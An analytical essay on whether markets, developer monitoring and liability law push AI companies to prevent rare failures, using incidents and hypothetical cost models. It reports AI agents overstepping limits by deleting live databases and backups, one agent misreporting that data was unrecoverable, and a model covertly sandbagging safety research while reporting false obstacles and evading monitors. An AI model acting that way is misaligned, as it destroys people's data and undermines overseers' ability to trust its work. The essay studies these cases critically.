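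Low-stakes products can also be released with obvious faults. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved bizarrely in long conversations. Its developers evidently hadn't expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns. Google seemingly never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Both faults came to light quickly because many people ran into them. A developer would have much less warning of a one-in-a-million failure.

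Unreliability also didn't keep agents off the market for long. Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in 2025, and by January 2026 Daniela Amodei was describing developers who ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the whole time they were working. A buyer can tolerate an unreliable agent if it saves enough time and somebody can usually repair its mistakes, unlike the harm from a car crash.

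### Agents that deleted customers' data

Two cases show what vendors do when an agent's failure is expensive, public and easy to trace. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. It had kept changing code during a freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters. It then wrongly reported to Lemkin that the data could not be recovered.

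The agent could do this because Replit used the same database for development and for the live app. Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate the two by default. Replit also made it easier to restore data, gave the agent access to the company's instructions for restoring it, and added a mode that let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the separation would reach all users within weeks and that Lemkin would receive compensation. He stayed a customer, and SFist (2025) quotes him praising "mega improvements".

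The main change is still in place. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read it only through a copy. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database can still reach the live one when the user publishes the app, but Replit flags those that could remove data and asks for approval. According to SaaStr's account, users still had no way to enforce a complete freeze on code changes after the new features were added.

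AI Incident Database's *Railway API* records a similar loss in April 2026. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which serves car-rental businesses. The agent was supposed to be working in a test environment, but it used an access token with broad permissions to delete the data from Railway, which hosted it. The deletion also disrupted the car-rental businesses, which had not chosen the agent.

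Railway recovered the data and changed its product. Writing for the company, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that customers who deleted data through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Deletions through its programming interface, which the agent had used, took effect immediately. Railway extended the 48-hour window to those deletions too. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* noted at the time that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had announced anything similar.

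A Railway customer had already lost data through the same interface on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, and asked for help in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*. An employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. The thread doesn't show whether an AI agent caused that loss. Railway introduced the longer window only after the PocketOS case had become news, which suggests that publicity did more than the loss itself to prompt the change.

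Other customers then added to the pressure. After reading about PocketOS, the user sungkhum asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether Railway planned to change the features that had made the damage worse, and learned of the new grace period. Another user in the discussion wanted access keys with narrower permissions, which would have dealt with a different cause of the incident.

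These cases support the optimists' view for failures of a particular kind. The victims noticed within hours, knew which product was responsible and could describe the damage in public. In both cases the vendor also had a fairly cheap remedy, which limited the damage an agent could do but did not make the agent less likely to err. Such remedies are sensible, but each protects only the systems that use it, and agents have continued to delete data elsewhere. In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

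### Losses that buyers can tolerate

The main objection to the optimists' view is that even a buyer that sees every failure will pay for reliability only until its own remaining losses are tolerable. It may have little reason to care about losses that fall on others.

Suppose each failure does $1,000 of harm, of which $100 falls on the bank and $900 on account holders who never learn the cause. Like the informed but self-interested users described earlier, the bank would pay only $100 to prevent each failure. If all of the hypothetical chatbot's interactions came from such buyers, together they would pay about $108 million a year for a version that failed a hundredth as often.

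Optimists can reply that a developer usually improves one product for everybody. If the safer chatbot costs $80 million a year more to provide, the buyers' $108 million covers it, and account holders avoid more than $970 million of harm without paying anything. The buyers' share of the harm only has to exceed the cost of the improvement. But if the safer chatbot cost $200 million a year more, the developer would lose money on it, even though it would prevent more than five times that amount of harm.

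The reply is strongest when a failure hurts both buyers and outsiders. Railway's change protects the car-rental businesses because they depend on the data PocketOS wants to keep. The reply is weaker for security flaws in AI-written code, which mainly hurt people other than the company using the coding tool.

A developer may also be able to limit extra safety to customers who pay for it. It could offer banks a version with additional checks and leave the standard chatbot unchanged. The banks' demand for reliability would then not protect anyone from the standard version's failures.

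## The view that liability law can supply the missing price

Supporters of the third view accept that much of the harm from rare failures doesn't affect what customers buy or how much they will pay, but think that courts can make developers pay for that harm. People can sue the developer of a chatbot that harms them even if they have never used it. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, whatever its customers know or want.

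### Why damages work when customers know nothing

If a court made the developer of the hypothetical chatbot pay $1,000 for every failure that does $1,000 of harm, the developer's priced share would be 100%. In the priced-share model, it would then spend $154 million a year on care, and failures would fall from 3,000 a day to 137. This incentive wouldn't depend on users knowing the failure rate, and harm to outsiders would cost the developer as much as harm to customers.

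Damages also help when users can't judge a product's safety. In the earlier example, a developer lost money by spending $1 per user per year on a safer chatbot, because users couldn't tell it from a worse one. If both developers had to pay damages, the worse chatbot would cost its developer an extra $3.65 per user per year, while the safer one would cost an extra $1.04, including the $1 improvement. The safer product could sell for $2.61 less, and customers who looked only at the price would choose it.

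This example assumes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) compares this to the rule for owners of dangerous animals. In many places, a tiger's owner has to pay if the tiger hurts someone, even if the owner took precautions.

Most accident claims instead require negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. In theory this rule can work just as well, because if courts treated any spending below $154 million as careless, the developer would spend that much to avoid paying damages. But a court would have to know which precautions were worth their cost, and it couldn't tell from one bad answer among a million good ones whether more testing would have prevented that answer.

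Product liability, the law on defective products, raises a similar problem. Under the AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill (text on congress.wiki), a plaintiff who blamed a system's design would generally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk. For a language model, that could mean showing that a different training method would have removed a failure that even the developer can't reproduce.

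### Whether lawsuits are worth their cost

Even if damages make products safer, lawsuits are an expensive way to do it. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) consider three benefits of making firms pay for injuries to their own customers. The threat of damages can make products safer, higher prices can warn buyers about dangerous ones, and victims receive compensation. They argue that each benefit is smaller than it looks because markets, regulators and insurers already provide part of it. For example, Odwalla's sales of natural juices fell by 90% in 1996 after contaminated products killed one person and made sixty others ill.

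According to Polinsky and Shavell, researchers had studied several widely sold products and found no measurable improvement in safety from product liability for any of them. For every dollar that victims received, the two sides together spent more than a dollar on legal expenses.

In the priced-share model, the argument for liability is stronger when market pressure is weak. If market pressure alone makes the developer bear 50% of the harm from failures, full liability would save society about $15 million a year before legal expenses. But the remaining failures would still do $50 million of harm a year, and compensating the victims could easily cost another $50 million in legal expenses, which is more than liability would save. If the market made the developer bear only 10% of the harm, full liability would save $335 million a year for the same legal expenses.

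Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is weakest for widely sold products, such as drugs and cars. Journalists and regulators watch these products closely, and their makers have a lot of sales to lose. A chatbot with 300 million users is also widely sold. But Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that buyers are less likely to notice harm that is infrequent, hard to trace to a product, or delayed for years, and that a firm may then lose few sales or none. Rare AI failures often fit this description. Chatbots also face less safety regulation than drugs or cars, so liability can add more.

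Their scepticism mainly concerns injuries to customers. They think the case for liability is stronger when a firm harms strangers, such as fishermen who lose their catch after an oil spill. Account holders who get wrong answers from a bank's chatbot are in a similar position, at least in relation to the chatbot's developer.

In their reply, *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) argue that the evidence comes nowhere near showing that lawsuits add nothing to the safety that markets and regulators provide. They also say that Polinsky and Shavell ignore other benefits entirely. Goldberg and Zipursky are leading defenders of the theory that tort law, which lets people sue over wrongful harm, exists partly so that victims can hold wrongdoers to account, a benefit that accident statistics don't measure. Polinsky and Shavell stood by their conclusion in *A Skeptical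 Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*.

Part of this dispute is about the purpose of the law, which evidence about safety can't settle. On the factual part, studies of products that buyers and regulators already watched closely are weak evidence about harm that hardly anyone notices. But the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* raises a more general worry. It reviews the evidence and concludes that product liability doesn't produce efficient levels of safety in practice. It also warns that courts may treat new risks more harshly than familiar ones, which could discourage products that are safer than those they would replace.

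### Victims who never recover

Many victims of rare failures would never sue, either because they wouldn't know that the chatbot caused their loss or because $1,000 wouldn't be worth the trouble. If one victim in twenty recovers $1,000, damages give the developer a priced share of only 5%, which in the model is too little to prevent much of the harm.

One solution is to increase the damages. If a fraction *q* of victims each recover an amount *D*, the developer expects to pay *qD* per failure. This equals the harm, *h*, when *D* = *h*/*q*. If one victim in twenty recovers damages, that victim needs to receive twenty times the $1,000 harm, or $20,000. Polinsky and Shavell recommended this formula in a 1998 article on punitive damages, which are damages beyond the amount needed to compensate the victim.

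American law wouldn't usually allow such a large award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An award of nine times the compensation would bring the total to $10,000 and the developer's share to 50%. In the model, that share is enough to achieve most of the benefit. The bigger obstacle is that courts generally reserve punitive damages for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness, so a developer with a sensible testing programme might never have to pay them.

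Courts would also struggle to choose the right multiplier, because they can't easily count the victims who never come forward. Larger awards would attract more claims, too. If the prospect of $20,000 led one victim in five to sue successfully, the developer would pay four times the total harm and spend too much on care.

Lawmakers could instead help more victims recover damages. In a class action, many people with similar claims sue together, so even small losses can justify the cost of a lawyer. Polinsky and Shavell cite a settlement that covered about six million users of diet drugs. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, would allow class actions against the developers of the most advanced models and stop developers from forcing claimants into private arbitration. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering an injury,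 which would help people who learn of the harm late but not those who never learn of it.

### Harm that no individual victim can prove

Sometimes statistics show that a product harmed many people without showing which ones. For example, an illness might have a base rate of 10 cases per million people a year without a chatbot, and a rate of 15 per million among the chatbot's users. If nothing else explains the difference, the chatbot causes 5 of every 15 cases, so the chance that it caused any particular user's illness is one third.

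In an ordinary civil lawsuit, a claimant has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. With 300 million users, there would be 4,500 cases of harm a year, of which the chatbot would cause 1,500, or one in three. If the statistics are the only evidence, every user who sues will lose, and the developer will pay nothing for the harm its chatbot caused.

The same rule can also make a developer pay for more harm than it caused. Once a product more than doubles the base rate of an illness, every claimant passes the test, including people who would have fallen ill anyway. The table covers the case where every victim sues and courts have only statistical evidence.

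| Cases per million users | Cases the chatbot caused | Chance that it caused a given case | Cases the developer pays for | Priced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 17% | 0 | 0% |
| 15 | 5 | 33% | 0 | 0% |
| 21 | 11 | 52% | 21 | 191% |
| 30 | 20 | 67% | 30 | 150% |

A developer whose chatbot causes 11 cases per million could therefore escape liability by preventing two of them, and would then have no financial reason under this rule to prevent the other nine.

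Courts could avoid this by awarding damages in proportion to the chance of causation. If each of the 4,500 people who fell ill received a third of their loss, the developer would pay the full cost of 1,500 cases. But the people whom the chatbot harmed would receive only a third of their losses, while others would receive money for illnesses it didn't cause. Courts in several American states do something similar when a doctor's mistake has reduced a patient's chance of recovery.

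AI cases may often have better evidence than this. A saved conversation can show that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose and that the user took it soon afterwards, which may raise the probability that the chatbot caused the harm well above one half. Records are less useful when the harm has several possible causes, as with depression. They are also less useful to someone harmed by a flaw in AI-written code, because the programmer's employer probably holds the conversation.

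### Damages larger than the developer can pay

A firm cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to be careful if it could cause more harm than it can pay for. Shavell analysed this in 1986, in *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

Suppose a developer with assets of $500 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, of which the developer expects to pay only $500 million, or 10%. A precaution that halved the size of the disaster would save society an average of $2.5 billion a year but save the developer nothing, because even the smaller disaster would bankrupt it.

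Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, describes the same problem in an essay for Noema. If an AI system killed a million people, the compensation would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the developer would have no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster might be.

This matters less for thousands of small failures, which a large developer could probably pay for even with a multiplier. But a new company with few assets, or a small group that releases a model for anyone to download, might not be able to pay for even one serious injury.

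### Weil's proposal

Weil wants developers to pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that reveals a risk of a much larger one.

In the example above, the developer's assets would fail to cover an average of $4.5 billion of harm a year. Suppose the weaknesses behind this risk also cause ten smaller incidents a year, each doing $1 million of harm. If courts added $450 million in punitive damages to each award, the developer would expect to pay the missing $4.5 billion a year. A precaution that halved both the smaller incidents and the risk of disaster would then save it about $2.25 billion a year in punitive damages.

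This requires two changes to American law, which Weil sets out in a summary of his argument, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The first would make developers strictly liable, so victims would no longer have to prove negligence. The second would make punitive damages much easier to obtain. Weil has also proposed that developers carry more liability insurance as their models become more dangerous, according to an advertisement for a talk he gave in February (Harvard College, 2026).

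A serious objection is that a developer could prevent the smaller incidents without reducing the risk of disaster. It might block the particular errors that had led to lawsuits but leave the underlying weakness in place. It would then avoid the punitive damages, and everyone else would lose a warning. Weil accepts that this could happen, and in the discussion of his summary he replies that the damages should depend heavily on how much preventing a given kind of smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. This is sensible in principle, but a court would need to know how closely the two are linked, which AI researchers dispute.

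Courts would also have to estimate the probability and cost of a disaster that had never happened. If one expert put the yearly risk at one in a thousand and another at one in a hundred thousand, their estimates would imply awards that differ by a factor of about a hundred. An award of $450 million for $1 million of harm is far above the ratio that the Supreme Court normally allows. Since that limit comes from the Constitution, an ordinary statute might not be able to remove it. If the disaster is the first serious incident, courts will have had no earlier case in which to award the damages.

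Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung support a smaller role for lawsuits, arguing that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) answers that liability directly addresses the main problem with advanced AI, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. For risks that could bankrupt a developer, however, that advantage depends on whether courts can successfully apply the punitive damages he proposes.

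### The law in December 2026

The Trump administration favours lawsuits over new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. But few court decisions establish how careful developers have to be, or how to divide the blame between a developer and a business that uses its model.

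The gap may be widest for agents that act without instructions. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main American law against hacking requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent breaks into a system on its own. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

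Courts are already dealing with claims about chatbots and mental health. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (late February 2026) reports that a court had combined several cases involving ChatGPT into one coordinated proceeding in California, and that the claimants' lawyers planned to file more. Coordination lets one judge handle questions the cases share, which makes each claim cheaper to pursue. The claimants may still struggle to prove causation, because many people have mental health crises without using a chatbot.

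In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters, agreed to settle lawsuits from several families who blamed the chatbots for harm to their children, including suicides. Settlements like these cost developers money but set no precedent for later victims. In October, Kahn reported that Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy. People with unpaid claims against a bankrupt company usually must compete with its other creditors for what remains.

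Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make suing easier:

- The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also promises civil penalties, which could make a developer pay even when no victim sues.
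- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.
- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.

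None of these is law. The first two focus on third parties, for whom Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is strongest, and may do little for a user who takes a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice. California considered making large developers liable for critical harms, but left this out of SB 53, the law it eventually passed. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes the words "No liability" from the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, as his summary of the change.

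The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Someone with only a one-in-three chance of having been harmed by the product could still lose.

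The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses such as those from bad investment advice. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over carelessness, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents with AI agents.

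## Whether developers see and fix failures that customers miss

The first factual question that divides the three views is whether developers notice and fix failures that customers miss. The average user of the hypothetical chatbot would wait 274 years to encounter a failure, but all 3,000 failures that occur each day pass through the developer's computers. Optimists expect the developer to notice them and improve the product before journalists or courts get involved. Critics doubt that it would spend much on failures its customers can't see.

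A developer can store a conversation without knowing that something went wrong in it. To fix a rare failure, the developer has to find one bad answer among a million good ones, then decide that preventing the next one is worth the cost. Leading companies have at times failed at both steps, though they have also reduced failures that few of their customers would ever have met.

### Distress among ChatGPT's users

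The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of three kinds of distress, and how much an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, improved its answers to those users.

| Kind of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in poor answers in real use | Good answers on hard tests, before and after | Fall in poor answers according to clinicians |
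|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27%, 92% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77%, 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 50%, 97% | 42% |

In the second row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. A poor answer is one that doesn't fully follow OpenAI's guidance for such conversations. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the others. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce poor answers, so the scores don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

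The shares of users and messages measure distress, not failures by ChatGPT. If the same shares of users applied to today's 1.2 billion weekly users, about 840,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.8 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning. Many would be in distress even without a chatbot, and ChatGPT may answer most of them well.

OpenAI reported how much the rate of poor answers fell, but not the rate itself. In mid-2025 users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, of which 0.05% is 1.25 million. If ChatGPT had answered 10% of those badly, a 65% fall would have cut poor answers from 125,000 a day to about 44,000. If it had answered 0.1% badly, the number would have dropped from 1,250 to about 440. Both cases fit OpenAI's figures, so outsiders can't tell how much harm remains.

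Experts also disagree about what counts as a good answer. The clinicians reached the same verdict on an answer 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 58% expected if two people each approved 70% of answers at random. An automated grader marked only 3% of answers as faulty on the emotional reliance test, but that result may depend on whose judgement the grader imitates.

Some outside evidence supports the improvement. An MIT lab that had earlier worked with OpenAI found that the new model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an article on the MIT Media Lab's site. This is good evidence for the optimists, since in any given week more than 99% of users would have had no conversation in which the improvement mattered.

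### Why rare failures are hard to find

A very accurate detector can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm if the failure it looks for is rare. OpenAI compares its detection problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test correctly identifies 99% of people who have it (its sensitivity) and 99% of people who don't (its specificity). Among a million people, 100 have the disease, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are correct.

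The table applies the same test to other base rates, meaning how common the condition is in the whole population.

| Base rate | Correct alarms per million | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 1,485 | 9,985 | 13% |
| 0.07% | 693 | 9,993 | 6.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

If the hypothetical developer ran such a detector on all 3 billion daily interactions, it would catch 2,970 of the 3,000 failures and raise 30 million false alarms. Reviewing every flagged conversation would take about 150,000 people, each checking 200 a day.

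The developer could pass the flagged conversations to a second detector and then a third. If each was 99% accurate and made its mistakes independently of the others, all three would flag about 5,900 conversations a day, and roughly half of those would be real failures. Thirty people could read them all. Real detectors are unlikely to be so independent, because an odd but harmless conversation that triggers one will often trigger the next. Each detector also finds only the kinds of failure that its designers thought of.

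Estimating how often failures happen is easier than catching each one. Staff could read a random sample of 100,000 conversations flagged by the first detector and expect to find about ten failures. That would give a rough failure rate, but it would not reliably show whether last month's repair had removed a third of the failures, because the count would vary by about three through chance alone.

A small measurement error can also be larger than the rate of a rare condition. Suppose that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that analysts believe their detector wrongly flags 1% of the others when it actually flags 1.1%. After subtracting the false alarms they expect, they would estimate the share at 0.17%, more than twice the true figure. OpenAI similarly warns that its own estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

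### Who reads the conversations

OpenAI already has too many alarms for too few readers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

OpenAI has many more people reading chats for another purpose, which is to improve its models. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported on this reading of users' prompts, drawing on leaked documents. The readers reportedly number in the hundreds and are all contractors, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). Reading typical chats is a sensible way to improve typical answers, but it seldom turns up rare failures. If 300 people each read 200 randomly chosen exchanges a day, they would find a one-in-a-million failure about every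 17 days on average.

AI systems can read far more conversations than human reviewers can. On its alignment research blog, OpenAI describes using AI judges to review millions of conversations and explain what went wrong in them. Users had complained about some of the problems the judges found, or hinted at them through a change of tone. Other problems appeared to be imperceptible to users, which is the kind of failure that optimists expect developers to find and customers to miss. But an AI judge may share the blind spots of the model it is judging, and OpenAI still needs people to decide what to do about the most serious cases.

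Those decisions can be hard even when the reviewers have read everything. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that a small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt others, and can ban their accounts. In June 2025 a user described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and that management decided against it. Months later the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

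The decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. Most people who describe violence to a chatbot will never shoot anyone, so a company that reported all of them would send the police to many innocent users. But the two mistakes harm different people. A customer who gets an unjustified police visit will probably complain and leave, while the victims of a shooting may never have used the product.

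### Faults that slipped past the tests

Sometimes customers notice a problem before the developer does. In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month and found three separate faults in the systems that run its models. It described them that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

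The first fault appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

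Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. This is a problem for the optimists' argument, because customers may value the same privacy that makes rare failures harder to find.

Anthropic began to release a fix for the first fault on 4 September, only days after it understood the problem. But finding the fault took weeks and a growing number of complaints, even though it affected 0.8% of requests, 8,000 times the rate of a one-in-a-million fault. A much rarer fault might never have produced enough complaints to stand out.

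A failure can also be severe in a small class of work, so that the people who do that work notice it while everyone else is satisfied. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and report obstacles that did not exist. On matched programming tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when researchers presented the work as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

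The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. The case is worrying because the model hid its lack of effort. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, and the company hasn't found the exact cause.

OpenAI was unusually well placed to discover this failure because its own researchers were getting the bad work and could give the model the same task under two descriptions. An outside customer who suspected something similar would need about 500 graded items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 16%. Few customers would run such a test unless they already had a reason to be suspicious.

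### The update that users preferred

The clearest case of commercial signals favouring a worse product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the release, OpenAI had run A/B tests, giving some users the new version and comparing their behaviour with that of users who kept the old one. Users preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. An internal team that specialised in the model's behaviour said that the new version felt off. OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy to weigh against the favourable results, and it released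 the new version anyway.

The company began to withdraw the update three days later. It acknowledged that it hadn't caught the problem before launch and that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for people's mental health. The quick reversal supports the optimists, but many people had noticed the flattery and complained about it publicly, so it was not a rare failure in the sense used here, although the worst harm it caused may have been rare.

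A/B tests are much better at measuring what users like than at finding rare harm. Suppose a developer gives each of two versions to 100,000 people, who each have ten interactions a day for a week. A rise of one percentage point in the share of people who return each day would be easy to detect. If the new version also doubled a failure rate of one in a million interactions, the developer could expect 14 failures instead of 7. Even if the developer recognised every failure, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The test can therefore make a more harmful version look like an improvement.

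More data won't help if users like the behaviour that harms them. Anthropic researchers found that users gave higher ratings to conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs or taking over their decisions.

The same newspaper investigation describes users who spent weeks or months under the influence of their conversations with ChatGPT, which had offered to help people talk to spirits or plan a suicide. OpenAI had such conversations but didn't see how widespread they were. Its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and the company wasn't yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

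OpenAI did have one early warning, a study with MIT published in March 2025 that had troubling findings about the heaviest users. Safety researchers at the company suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The suggestion was set aside for months, until reports emerged of how severely some users had been affected. OpenAI had added the reminders by October.

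The sceptical colleagues may have been right about the study. But evidence of rare harm is nearly always thin at first, so a company that waits for strong evidence will tend to act only after many people have been harmed. Break reminders also reduce the time people spend with the product, which gives a company a commercial reason to ask for more evidence for them than for a feature that users love.

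### A safeguard that most users can't notice

A later safeguard was a more direct test of whether ordinary users reward protection against rare harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger. For example, a user might hint in one conversation at wanting to hurt somebody, then ask a question in a later one that sounds harmless by itself. A specialised model writes the summaries, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

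In tests that imitated these situations across several conversations, the changes improved ChatGPT's rate of safe answers by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. In everyday chats, it found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

This result is what one would expect if rare failures barely affect customer demand. A developer that compared the two versions only by asking ordinary users which they preferred would see no benefit from its work. But OpenAI was checking whether the summaries made normal answers worse, so the result doesn't show that users don't value the protection. They might have chosen the version with summaries if they had known it made ChatGPT safer in a crisis.

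OpenAI introduced the summaries anyway. It may have done so because its staff cared about the people at risk, or because of the lawsuits and bad publicity it was already facing over ChatGPT and mental health. Either way, a developer will sometimes add safeguards that users don't notice if it has a reason other than everyday user satisfaction. The summaries were also an easy case because they didn't make ordinary chats worse. If a safeguard annoyed one user in a hundred, OpenAI would have had to introduce it despite worse results on the kind of tests that favoured the sycophantic update.

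### Alerts that parents didn't receive

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. Parents can link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert in some high-risk situations. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, with the same prompts and kinds of accounts each time. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product an unacceptable risk.

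The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts in total. After the launch, ChatGPT also failed to refer the user to outside help in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have, but it generally refused to give instructions for suicide or self-harm.

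OpenAI disputes the findings. It told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute suspects instead that alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations. Both explanations fit the results, because the older accounts had both a longer history and enough time to finish linking. Testing new accounts a day or two after linking them would help show which explanation is right.

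If the institute is right, the rarity of emergencies in teenagers' conversations may explain the design. A system that alerted parents to every worrying sentence would mostly raise false alarms, and parents might start to ignore it. Waiting for a pattern would reduce false alarms, but the system would then miss a teenager who mentions suicide once, on a new account.

OpenAI also cites its own larger-scale data, which show that ChatGPT displayed crisis hotlines to users under 18 more often during the period of the study. This is compatible with the institute's figure, because ChatGPT can display more hotlines in total and still miss a quarter of the cases in which a teenager needs one.

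Missed referrals are rare as a share of all ChatGPT conversations, but they may be common among teenagers in a crisis. Parents are also poorly placed to put pressure on the company, because a parent who receives no alert can't tell whether the child is fine or the alert has failed, and may feel reassured. The problem came to light only when an institute posed as teenagers in trouble. The institute gets part of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it evaluates, though it keeps editorial control over its results.

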